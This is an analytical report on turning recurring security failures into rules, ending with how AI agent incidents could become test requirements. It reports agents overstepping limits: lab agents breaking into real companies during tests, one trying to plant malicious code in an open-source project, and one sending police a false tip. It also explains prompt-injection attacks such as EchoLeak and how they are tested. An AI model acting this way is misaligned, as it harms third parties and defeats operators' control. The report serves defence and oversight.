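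The US power industry already had compulsory security rules, called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them with the industry, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard to address a specific risk. It did so in January 2023 with Order No. 887, which required a standard for monitoring traffic inside power companies' networks. Inside Cybersecurity's *FERC issues final rule to develop new reliability standards* described the order as a response to SolarWinds.

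FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) restates a more general reason that FERC had given. The existing standards concentrated on keeping intruders out, which left a gap for threats introduced through a trusted supplier or an authorised person. An attacker already inside could gain wider privileges, move between devices or run malicious code unnoticed. This description closely fits SolarWinds, but it would also cover a dishonest employee.

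NERC responded with CIP-015-1, which has three requirements. A power company must monitor its protected networks to detect and evaluate unusual activity, keep the data about that activity, and protect the data from deletion or alteration, since an intruder would want to erase it. The company chooses its monitoring method. The standard applies to high-impact grid systems and to medium-impact ones with outside connections. FERC asked only for a feasibility study on the rest, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Orders Development of New Internal Network Security Monitoring Standards*. Regional bodies audit compliance, and violators face penalties.

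NERC submitted the standard in June 2024, 17 months after the order. FERC approved it in mid-2025 but also decided that it was too narrow. The standard needed a second round of drafting because Order No. 887 had called for monitoring across the "CIP-networked environment", a term that neither FERC nor NERC had defined. NERC took it to mean the area inside the electronic perimeter and argued that companies should focus their limited resources there. FERC had also meant certain systems outside the perimeter that control access to it, because an attacker who compromised one of them could enter through a trusted connection. FERC gave NERC until September 2026 to propose extending the standard to those systems.

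Companies also get a long time to prepare. According to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*, compliance starts about three years after approval, and many companies get two more years. The first companies will therefore have to comply about eight years after the SolarWinds disclosure, and others about ten. Until then, there can be no evidence on whether the required monitoring catches intruders.

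### What people who work under the grid standards say about them

*The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin et al., 2025) reports interviews with 22 professionals who had written, applied or audited the CIP standards. The researchers found them through professional networks and spoke to each for about an hour between May and July 2024. Most had more experience complying with the standards than auditing them, and the paper presents its results as illustrations, not as a survey of the industry. The counts below show how many interviewees raised a point, which is weaker evidence than measuring how often it happens.

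All 22 valued the standards as a baseline for security, and 19 called most of them very prescriptive. Eight thought detailed rules were necessary for companies and auditors to understand a requirement the same way, but 16 warned that detail becomes outdated. One said the password rule, which requires a minimum length and a mix of character types, excludes the long, simple passphrases that security specialists now prefer. Another described a duty to review every source of software updates every 35 days, which he called probably the industry's biggest waste of time. Many suppliers do not label which updates concern security, so staff have to sort them and document that they did.

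Newer standards that state only an objective have different problems. Fourteen participants said companies could struggle with them, and several said small companies want to be told exactly what to do because they lack the staff to design their own solution. Six said such standards make audits longer, since the company and the auditor may interpret the objective differently. Vague wording causes disputes under either approach, as an earlier audit of compliance standards also found. CIP-015, for example, requires companies to look for "anomalous" traffic, and one participant expected each company and each supplier to interpret the word differently.

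The findings on incident reporting matter for any plan to base rules for agents on shared incidents. Every participant said the standards leave it unclear which incidents a company must report. Companies must report even attempts to compromise a system, and one participant said they see hundreds or thousands of these a day, so they could report a mass of noise or nothing at all. Eight participants said companies hesitate to report because they don't trust the agencies that receive the information or don't know what will happen afterwards. Mandatory reporting can therefore still produce a poor record of incidents. A blocked injection against an agent might count as an attempt, so a standard for agents would have to define what to report before anyone could count repeated incidents.

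Audits take a lot of work. One participant thought a company had spent about 2,000 hours collecting evidence for one, and nine described mock audits in which staff rehearse their answers. Ten thought the effort was out of proportion to its security value. Part of the burden comes from a rule that every item must comply, so a company that installs 99.9% of its updates on time is still in violation. Yet 17 thought fines were essential, and 12 thought current ones were too weak to deter everyone. The complaint about effort is specific enough to take seriously, though people who resent audits have a reason to play down their value. Proving that updates were installed leaves staff less time to look for intruders.

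Seventeen participants said that the search for agreement makes drafting slow, and some defended the delay. One gave the example of small generators that can restart the grid after a blackout. If a costly security rule drove their owners out of business, the grid would become less reliable. The drafters are volunteers, and six participants complained that suppliers outnumber the power companies that must follow the standards. Four saw conflicts of interest, including drafters who attended mainly to keep their own small companies out of a standard's scope.

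Eight participants cited CIP-015 as proof that the process can move faster, since NERC developed it in about a year after FERC ordered it. One participant, who had been a drafter, an auditor and an implementer, doubted that people understood how much it would burden power companies. A direct order seems to shorten the argument over whether to have a rule, but people still argue about what it should cover after it is approved, as they did over the networked environment.

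### CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is separate from CAISI, handles the fourth problem. Attackers keep breaking into organisations through software flaws that the maker has fixed, because the organisations have not installed the fix. They cannot install every fix at once. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021) reports 18,358 newly identified flaws in 2020, of which 10,342, or about 28 a day, ranked as critical or high severity.

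CISA decided to concentrate on flaws that attackers were actually using, whereas severity ratings describe how much damage a flaw could do. In November 2021 it issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01 (CISA, 2021), which set up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and required federal civilian agencies to fix every flaw in it by a stated date. The first edition had almost 300 entries (Anderson, *CISA Issues Deadline to Federal Agencies to Patch Hundreds of Known Vulnerabilities*). CISA had previously used emergency directives for individual flaws. The catalogue replaced that with a permanent mechanism (Clark Hill, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive*, 2021), so agencies are automatically required to fix any flaw CISA adds.

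A flaw must meet three conditions to enter the catalogue, which CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets out:

- it has a number in the CVE system, the public register of software vulnerabilities
- reliable evidence exists that attackers have exploited it
- there is a clear way to remedy it, such as an update from the maker

Several of the agent failures described earlier would not qualify for the catalogue. ShareLeak has a CVE number and a fix but no confirmed exploitation, so it fails the second condition. The Replit deletion fails the first because it involved no numbered flaw to patch. Prompt injection in general fails the third because no update removes it. A similar catalogue for agents would need to list something other than individual flaws, perhaps classes of incident, and would have to accept a limit on the agent's permissions as a remedy.

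The 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress on the catalogued flaws but did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek. It was binding because a federal law lets the Department of Homeland Security issue compulsory directions to civilian agencies. The directive did not apply to private companies, but CISA encouraged them to use the catalogue too.

On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive, BOD 26-04, which keeps the catalogue but changes the deadlines. It ranks each flaw by four criteria: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and how much control a successful attack would give the attacker. According to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026), agencies must fix a flaw within three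 days if it meets at least three of these criteria, whereas federal deadlines had averaged between two and three weeks. In the worst cases, agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in, because installing the fix does not remove an intruder. The new timelines apply from 7 December 2026.

CISA's justification is partly that AI may shorten the time between a fix's release and the first attack on the flaw. It also expects the new ranking to save work. At one agency it studied, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline, and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, welcomed the clearer criteria but doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline now. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and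 notes that the guidance does not address flaws that have no update.

The directive also affects cloud companies, although CISA has no direct authority over them. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, announced that its matching vulnerability rules would become mandatory by the same December date. Cloud companies that want federal customers will then have to follow those rules.

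Verizon's 2026 data breach report, cited by CISA officials in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose to 43 days. These figures cover organisations in general, so they do not show how well federal agencies complied. Isolating the directive's effect would require comparing federal agencies with similar organisations it does not cover, or comparing how quickly the same agencies fixed flaws before and after CISA listed them. Faster patching would still be only an indirect sign of fewer break-ins.

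CISA also recognises that the new directive leaves a large area uncovered. The directive concentrates on systems at the edge of a network. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) reports that CISA chose this focus because intruders who are already inside rely mostly on valid passwords and badly configured systems, and less on software flaws. Agencies need other measures against these intruders, such as dividing the network into separate parts. An AI agent with excessive permissions raises a similar problem, because the danger comes from access that someone granted on purpose.

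### How long the requirements took

The table counts from the attacks that made each problem widely known. Earlier attacks of the same kind would lengthen some of the delays.

| Case | Attacks | Written requirement | Duty to comply | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment-page scripts | 2018 | March 2022 | March 2025, about 6½ years later | Revision of the whole standard, then three years to prepare |
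| Default passwords | 2016 | June 2020 (ETSI standard) | April 2024 in the UK, about 7½ years later | A voluntary code and a standard before a law |
| Monitoring inside grid networks | December 2020 | June 2024, approved in 2025 | About 2028 to 2030, or 8 to 10 years later | Two years before the order, then drafting, approval and preparation |
| Exploited software flaws | Continuing | November 2021 (general directive) | Usually two to three weeks after listing; three days for the worst from December 2026 | The duty already exists, so CISA only has to add the flaw |

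The first two rules were possible because the attacks behind each had a clear common cause. Investigators could trace many thefts to altered scripts and many hijacked cameras to shared passwords, so the drafters knew what to stop. The SolarWinds attack revealed a less specific problem, that an intruder could get in through a trusted supplier. FERC responded with a general duty to watch for unusual activity, which left more room to dispute where to watch and what counts as unusual.

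The fixes also differ in how easy they are to check. An inspector can buy two cameras and see whether they share a password. An assessor can compare the scripts on a payment page with the company's inventory, though judging the written reason for each script takes more skill. An auditor checking a monitoring system has to decide whether the company would notice an intruder, and logs are only part of the evidence. A limit on whom an AI agent may email should be easy to check, like the password rule, while a duty to notice out-of-scope actions should be harder, like the monitoring standard.

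Someone with power over the companies then has to impose the rule. Card brands already had contracts with merchants and CISA already had authority over federal agencies, but Britain had to pass a law before anyone could fine a camera maker. Existing power does not guarantee speed. FERC could order a standard from the start, yet the grid case has the longest delay in the table, partly because its rule requires companies to buy and install equipment on systems they can rarely switch off.

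These explanations fit the four cases, but all four ended in a rule. Testing them would also require cases where attacks kept recurring and no rule followed, to see whether those cases lacked a common cause, a checkable fix or a body with the power to impose a rule. Attacks were also only one influence on the rules. Merchants' complaints about complexity narrowed the payment-page rules, drafters from small power companies tried to limit what the grid standards covered, and a presidential order on AI security shaped the timing of CISA's 2026 directive.

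The seven-year delay mattered less for the password rule than it would have for many others, because shared factory passwords were the same weakness in 2024 as in 2016. Microsoft's Copilot, however, was leaking data by a different route within about a year of the EchoLeak fix. A standard that prohibited only EchoLeak's route would have been out of date before most committees finished a first draft. CISA avoids much of this problem by putting the general duty in one document and a list of current flaws in another, which it can update without reopening the rule.

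## How could a recurring agent failure become a written test requirement?

CISA can add a software flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities with little argument because the flaw already has an identifying number, evidence of exploitation and a fix. An agent failure usually has none of these when someone first notices it. Before a committee can write a test, the company has to record what its agent did and share the record, and someone has to recognise the same weakness in other companies' reports.

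### What the record has to contain

An agent's failure is harder to reproduce than a conventional program's, which engineers can often trigger again by rerunning the program with the same input. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 said AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Investigators therefore depend heavily on logs the company kept while the agent was working.

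Pustozerova and colleagues drew up a preliminary list of what a report on an agent security incident should cover:

- the messages between the agent and its user, the agent's written reasoning, and the source and version of any outside data
- everything the agent read or changed, including its stored memory
- the tools it could use and the tools it did use, with the exact inputs and responses
- the identity, permissions and login tokens it used
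- the chain of delegation, from the person or agent that started the task to the agent that acted
- where several agents worked together, which ones took part and what messages they exchanged

To decide what to check, testers need to know which tools an agent had as well as which ones it used. Suppose an agent makes an unauthorised payment. If nobody had given it the payment tool, the access control failed, and a tester should try to get around that control. If the company had given it the tool, the control worked as designed and the agent had too much access. Readers can't tell which of these happened from a report that mentions only the payment.

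An attacker can plant an instruction in an agent's memory weeks before the agent acts on it. The log of the final session would show the agent following its own notes, so investigators would need a record of the earlier memory change to trace the instruction to the attacker. The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, and companies must keep those logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify log fields for tool calls, memory changes or delegation, and that a slow attack could outlast the six-month minimum.

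*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups and matches each to the evidence that would confirm it. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the material the agent read. Cognitive errors are visible faults in the agent's behaviour, such as overlooking a warning or misunderstanding a request, though the term doesn't imply that agents think as people do.

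The scheme has been applied to EchoLeak, an attack that used an email to extract data from Microsoft's Copilot. Public information shows that the malicious email got past the filters. It doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, investigators would need the full logs, the model's reasoning traces and a record of what Microsoft changed in its patch. Even the traces would not settle the question, because they may not match how the model reached its answer. Parnes recommends also keeping the logs of the systems the agent acts on, because the agent doesn't write them.

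Full logs contain private messages and trade secrets, so Ezell and colleagues propose that a company report the exact model version, the tools and a redacted log, and keep the complete log and a history of changes to the system for investigators. They note that Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for violations of its rules, but that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing.

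Keeping logs for 30 days may not be long enough. According to Parnes, the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. If a customer's agent did the same thing and it went unnoticed for as long, the logs would be gone before anyone looked for them. Automatic monitors won't reliably give an earlier warning. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

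### Who would receive the report

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at the May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Companies, researchers and governments share information continuously to learn from one another. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body of an event that meets a set definition. A committee looking for repeated weaknesses could use either, but the definitions determine which failures it would see.

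The most detailed plan for sharing incident reports is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* reports that members would disclose certain near misses, as well as incidents in which an AI system enters someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects a problem. A company would have to report an incident even if its agent believed it was in a simulation. Developers had told this to some of the agents that broke into real companies.

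The draft sets these deadlines:

- notice to affected organisations as soon as possible, and within 72 hours to customers whose data a company credibly believes it has exposed, a detail that Cybersecurity Dive reports
- a confidential first report to SAFE within four business days
- a preliminary public report within 30 days, where appropriate
- an update on the remedy within 90 days

SAFE would then look for recurring failures and recommend controls. It could also publish reusable tests, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which would complete most of the process of turning an incident into a test. But that announcement, dated 4 August 2026, presents SAFE as a draft for public comment, and its deadlines were not binding at that stage.

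On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies call AI "super intelligence" because an executive order requires federal agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits, and a near miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. They ask companies to report both voluntarily to CAISSI and the NSA.

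An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The National Law Review explains that an agent obeying a prompt injection is therefore acting on instructions, so the resulting leak isn't primarily a control incident. Parnes calls this a blind spot. There is a case for the exclusion because stopping an attacker and restraining an agent that nobody attacked often require different safeguards, and the leak may still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. However, a committee that looked for patterns only in control-incident reports would miss leaks through hidden instructions, the best-documented failure of agents in use. NIST may eventually cover both kinds of incident in one guide. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to update NIST's main incident guide with a part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI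 and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

Existing legal duties to report incidents mostly depend on serious harm. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for the rest. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Pustozerova and colleagues note that Article 73 doesn't cover flaws such as EchoLeak unless they cause one of the listed harms.

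Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models covers serious incidents. It applies to models that EU law classes as posing systemic risk, and their providers report to the EU's AI Office. Pustozerova and colleagues consider the code the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. They add that it acknowledges companies can't rely on reconstructing an incident afterwards, which is a reason to decide in advance what to log. A 2025 draft asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues found that the EU had not explained how to do the analysis.

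California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

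The table applies these definitions to the two agent failures with the strongest evidence.

| Scheme | Status | A leak through hidden instructions | A break-in by an agent during a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Draft, August 2026 | Reportable | Reportable |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary, October 2026 | Not a control incident | A control incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Law | Only if it causes a listed harm | Probably not, since it covers high-risk systems |
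| California's SB 53 | Law | Only in extreme cases | Only in extreme cases |

A committee would therefore have to rely mainly on voluntary reports for both failures. Companies might also have to describe the same event in several formats. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies already operate at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. The OECD has a common format for AI incidents. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that ETSI and ISO are considering basing a standard on this format, but warns that it lacks information security teams need.

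### How many incidents make a pattern

There seems to be no agreed number of incidents that should lead to a new rule. Neither the SAFE announcement nor the press accounts of the draft and the October practices give one. Counting incidents is also difficult, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of one failure are one incident or many. For example, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which a committee could reasonably record as one incident or 700.

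The simplest threshold would be a minimum number of independent organisations reporting the same weakness. If three companies report it, it probably isn't peculiar to one company's system. But the count depends on what "independent" means. Irregular ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's agents broke into other companies, so a committee would find three cases if it counted developers, but only one if it counted the organisations that set up the test environments.

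A severity threshold would let a committee act before the failure happens again. But the harm a failure causes depends partly on luck. When an agent in the British government's tests tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, the maintainer refused it. If a less careful maintainer had accepted the code, the same behaviour could have caused a serious incident.

The cause that repeated incidents share is the best guide to what a test should check. But companies seldom disclose the full root cause, so a committee that insisted on proof of it might wait a long time.

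A committee can require a test for a failure before it knows which protection to require. It should not copy CISA's condition that a clear remedy must exist, because that would exclude prompt injection. Whether a fix exists should instead affect what the rule demands.

A combined threshold would work better. The committee would always need a plausible shared cause, because otherwise it wouldn't know what to test. It would also need either incidents at two organisations that don't share the supplier at fault, or one sufficiently severe event. Requiring two organisations is a judgement, but a second independent case already rules out many explanations specific to one company, and waiting for a fifth would mostly show how common the failure is.

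The severe event could be a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews reporting in nine US safety-critical industries, from aviation and nuclear power to dams and pesticides. It cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. The ratio for agents could be quite different, but a committee that waited for harm would probably ignore most of the available evidence.

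One severe near miss should be enough to start a new rule when investigators can reproduce the failure, other companies use a similar arrangement, and every safeguard meant to prevent it failed. EchoLeak meets these conditions. The researchers published the steps, many companies' assistants read email from strangers, and the attack email got past all three of Microsoft's safeguards. A blocked attempt shows that at least one safeguard worked, so a committee could add it to the statistics without starting a new rule. This would also keep thousands of routine attempts from overwhelming the committee, a problem some power companies fear under their own reporting rules.

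### A worked example: test environments connected to the internet

Parnes writes that Anthropic's test machines were on the live internet because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Meta's incident came from the same fault. A committee would have to decide what that fault was before it could write a test requirement.

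Ezell and colleagues' categories suggest several possible causes. Training may have made the models too persistent in attacking whatever they found. The context included the open connection and the false statement about it. The models also failed to act on signs that their targets were real. All of these may have contributed, but better training would not show whether a laboratory's next environment was sealed. Nobody checked from inside the environment whether the statement about the network was true, and this is the failure a test can most directly detect.

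That description applies to any laboratory or contractor, whereas a rule about Irregular's network settings would apply only to Irregular. The Irregular cases would not count as coming from two independent organisations under the proposed threshold, but the break-ins were serious enough to justify a rule by themselves.

The following clause is an illustration and comes from no existing standard or draft. A committee would have to check its numbers against experience.

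1. Scope: This clause applies to any organisation that trains or evaluates an agent capable of attacking or altering other computer systems, even if it hires a contractor to run the environment.
2. Requirement: The agent must be able to connect only to destinations on a written list that the organisation and any contractor have both approved.
3. Test: Before the first run, and after any change to the network, tools, credentials or contractor, a tester who did not build the environment must try to reach unlisted destinations from inside it. The tester must try every channel available to the agent and must also set off a planted alarm.
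4. Pass condition: No attempt reaches an unlisted destination, the logs show every attempt, and the alarm stops the agent within 60 seconds. After a failure, the organisation must correct the fault and repeat the whole test before it starts the agent.
5. Evidence: The organisation must keep the approved list, the network settings, the instructions given to the agent and the complete test records, including failed tests, for two years.
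6. Review: The committee must review this clause 12 months after it takes effect, or within 60 days of a break-in from an environment that had passed. The clause lapses after 24 months unless the committee renews it.

The tester should target servers set up for the test, so that a successful connection harms nobody. Those servers keep their own logs, which the agent can't alter. The tester should try every channel, including ordinary web requests, software downloads, address lookups and any internal service with its own outside connection. Security researchers have repeatedly used such trusted services to get data out of Copilot.

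The pass condition allows no successful connections because an agent needs only one. This is reasonable for a network, where the tester can check each known route directly. Requiring that a model never follow a hidden instruction would be much harder.

Many of these measures come from the October practices, which recommend strict lists of permitted destinations, a monitored gateway and decoys called "canaries" that raise an alarm when an agent exceeds its limits. The practices also recommend that operators test their controls with both people and AI systems. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes a warning that operators should use AI for this only where its out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. Under the clause, a tester could therefore start with a simple script and bring in an agent after closing the obvious routes. Unlike the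 voluntary practices, the clause includes a pass condition and a duty to stop, so a company can fail to meet it.

An auditor would compare the documents. If the agent's instructions say that it is offline, the list of permitted destinations should be empty. The tester's attempts should appear in the gateway's log at matching times, and any that got through should also appear in the outside server's log. The auditor could then repeat part of the test, without notice, in an environment of their choice. A signed form saying that staff had checked the network would not be enough, since people at both organisations may have believed that someone had checked it.

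The committee should also test the clause before imposing it. The October practices suggest replaying an incident to check that stronger controls would have caught it. Here, engineers could recreate the faulty network settings with dummy targets and ask a tester who didn't know about the fault to follow the clause. If the tester missed the open connection, the committee would need to rewrite the clause.

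The clause would probably have caught the connection in the Anthropic and Meta cases. It offers less protection against agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, because a capable agent may find a route the tester did not try. Under the October practices, operators should expect agents to find and exploit such gaps frequently, so the clause also tests the alarm and the shutdown. It would not have addressed the British test or the false tip to the police, which need a separate rule requiring agents to stay within the task.

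### Objections from companies and their lawyers

Wei and Heim found that people and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting. Some firms also keep fewer records, which would leave a committee with less to study. In a healthcare survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports.

SAFE's draft offers no formal legal protection. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that the proposal had met very little resistance, but Nvidia helped write it, and a company risks less by supporting a draft than by filing a report that could damage it. The October practices raise similar concerns. In the National Law Review, two lawyers advise companies to consider having a lawyer direct investigations, where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. This is sensible for a client, but it could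 also keep other companies from learning what caused an incident.

Aviation is the usual model for solving this problem. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System but doesn't regulate airlines. It removes identifying details from reports, and the aviation regulator, with some exceptions, can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The US railway regulator copied the model and also put NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Like NASA, CAISSI can't fine the companies that report to it, but the railway case shows that this isn't enough to get companies to take part. Wei and Heim also doubt that AI developers, who compete intensely and already withhold technical information, would cooperate as airlines have.

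Research that Wei and Heim cite found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by 13%. A reporting duty for agents would need equally careful wording, or companies could dispute whether an action was "uninstructed" or "significant".

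The best arrangement is probably to make reporting serious harm compulsory and to protect people who voluntarily report near misses from punishment. Wei and Heim describe broad agreement in the research that people should not be penalized for reporting their own near misses. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that European aviation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting in this way and removes identifying details. The protection should cover only the report, so that a victim can still sue over the break-in itself.

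Confidentiality is a separate problem, because a report may identify a company even after its name is removed. Only a few laboratories train the most capable agents, so the type of model, the date and the contractor could together identify one of them. Pustozerova and colleagues propose using categories broad enough for each to contain several reports. They also warn that an attacker could deliberately cause an incident so that the victim's report would reveal its secrets. A standards committee can avoid some of this risk because it needs to know how the safeguard failed and in what configuration, but doesn't need customers' messages or the model's design. If the weakness has no fix yet, the committee may also have to delay publishing the test, since attackers could use the details to exploit it.

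The remaining objection is that committees will write rules for the last incident while agents fail in new ways. The illustrative clause reduces this risk by testing an assumption about the environment instead of one network setting, and by lapsing if nobody renews it, but it can't remove the risk because incident reports cover only past failures. Wei and Heim don't claim that reporting is the best way to make AI safer, and their study focuses on safety and rights incidents and leaves out attacks on AI systems. They suggest that outside experts who find hazards may need a separate reporting channel. A committee studying attacks would need such a channel. Security researchers discovered EchoLeak before it had any known victims, so a committee that accepted only companies' reports of harm would have had no record of it.

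## What can a security test of an agent show?

A prompt-injection test can only sample attacks, because nobody can try every sentence that might mislead an agent. Its result depends on who wrote the attacks, how often the tester tried each one and which safeguards were running. By contrast, a tester can check every known route out of a network.

### How a prompt-injection test works

The tester gives the agent a legitimate task, such as comparing suppliers' prices, and plants an instruction in the material the agent will read. The tester then checks whether the agent carried out that instruction. The accounts and data are fake, so a successful attack harms nobody.

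CAISI's January 2025 hijacking study used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings (an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack account and a bank), each with its own tools. CAISI fixed faults in some of the scenarios and added more serious planted tasks, including running a program from an untrusted address and sending out all of a user's cloud files. CAISI often got the agent to carry out these new tasks too.

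A tester can easily check the outcome when the harmful action appears in the tool log, but may also want to know whether the user would have noticed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested both. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes, and 464 people attacked 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. The attacker hides text instructing the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out, so the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

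In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model scored how well the final answer hid it. An attack had to score above 7 out of 10 to succeed. The organisers took that threshold from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A different threshold would have changed the success rates. Language models can also be unreliable judges. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked their successful attacks by hand, and warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers can fool a judge model just as they fool the agent.

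A tester also has to measure whether the agent still does its job. An agent could avoid every malicious email by refusing to open any email, but it would then be useless as an assistant. The tester can count how many legitimate tasks the agent completes with and without the safeguard, and with and without attacks. Nasr and colleagues studied four detectors, classifiers of the kind that EchoLeak got past, and found that many successful attacks looked like routine workplace notes. The detectors could not have caught these without also blocking much more text that was harmless, and they already raised more false alarms than the other defences. If a standard limited only the attack success rate, companies could meet it by making their agents refuse useful work.

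### From one attempt to many

A success rate depends on what the tester counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded with 8,648. The organisers divided successes by all attempts, which gives about 3.2% across the 13 models. Dividing by the submitted attempts would give 12.8%. A standard has to specify which rate companies must report, or they will quote the lower one.

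A low success rate per attempt can also hide how many scenarios are vulnerable. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, yet participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5%, and was successfully attacked in all 37. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures don't describe current products.

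An attacker who can send one email can usually send more. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 5% and k = 25, this is about 72%.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 25 | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
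| 5% | 72% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The formula can overestimate how much repeated attempts help an attacker. When CAISI tried each of five planted tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula would have predicted almost 100%. The most likely explanation is that some attacks worked nearly every time, while others rarely worked however often CAISI repeated them. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success in half of all scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average success rate is 5%, from which the formula predicts that 25 attempts would produce at least one success in 72% of scenarios, but the actual figure would be about 46%. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from each failure.

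CAISI recommends reporting each planted task separately because a low success rate for a damaging task may matter more than a high one for a harmless task. Its five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom.

A perfect score must also be interpreted carefully. Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials and no attack succeeds. If the true attack success rate were 1%, this result would occur about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the upper bound on the rate is about 1%, with 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials.

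That bound applies only to attacks like the ones sampled, and only if the trials were independent. If the tester used ten attack texts 30 times each, and each text either always works or never does, the 300 trials amount to ten observations and the upper bound is about 26%. Incidents in a count may not be independent either. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned against treating the 19 unauthorised actions in its tests as 19 independent breaches, because one agent carried out most of them.

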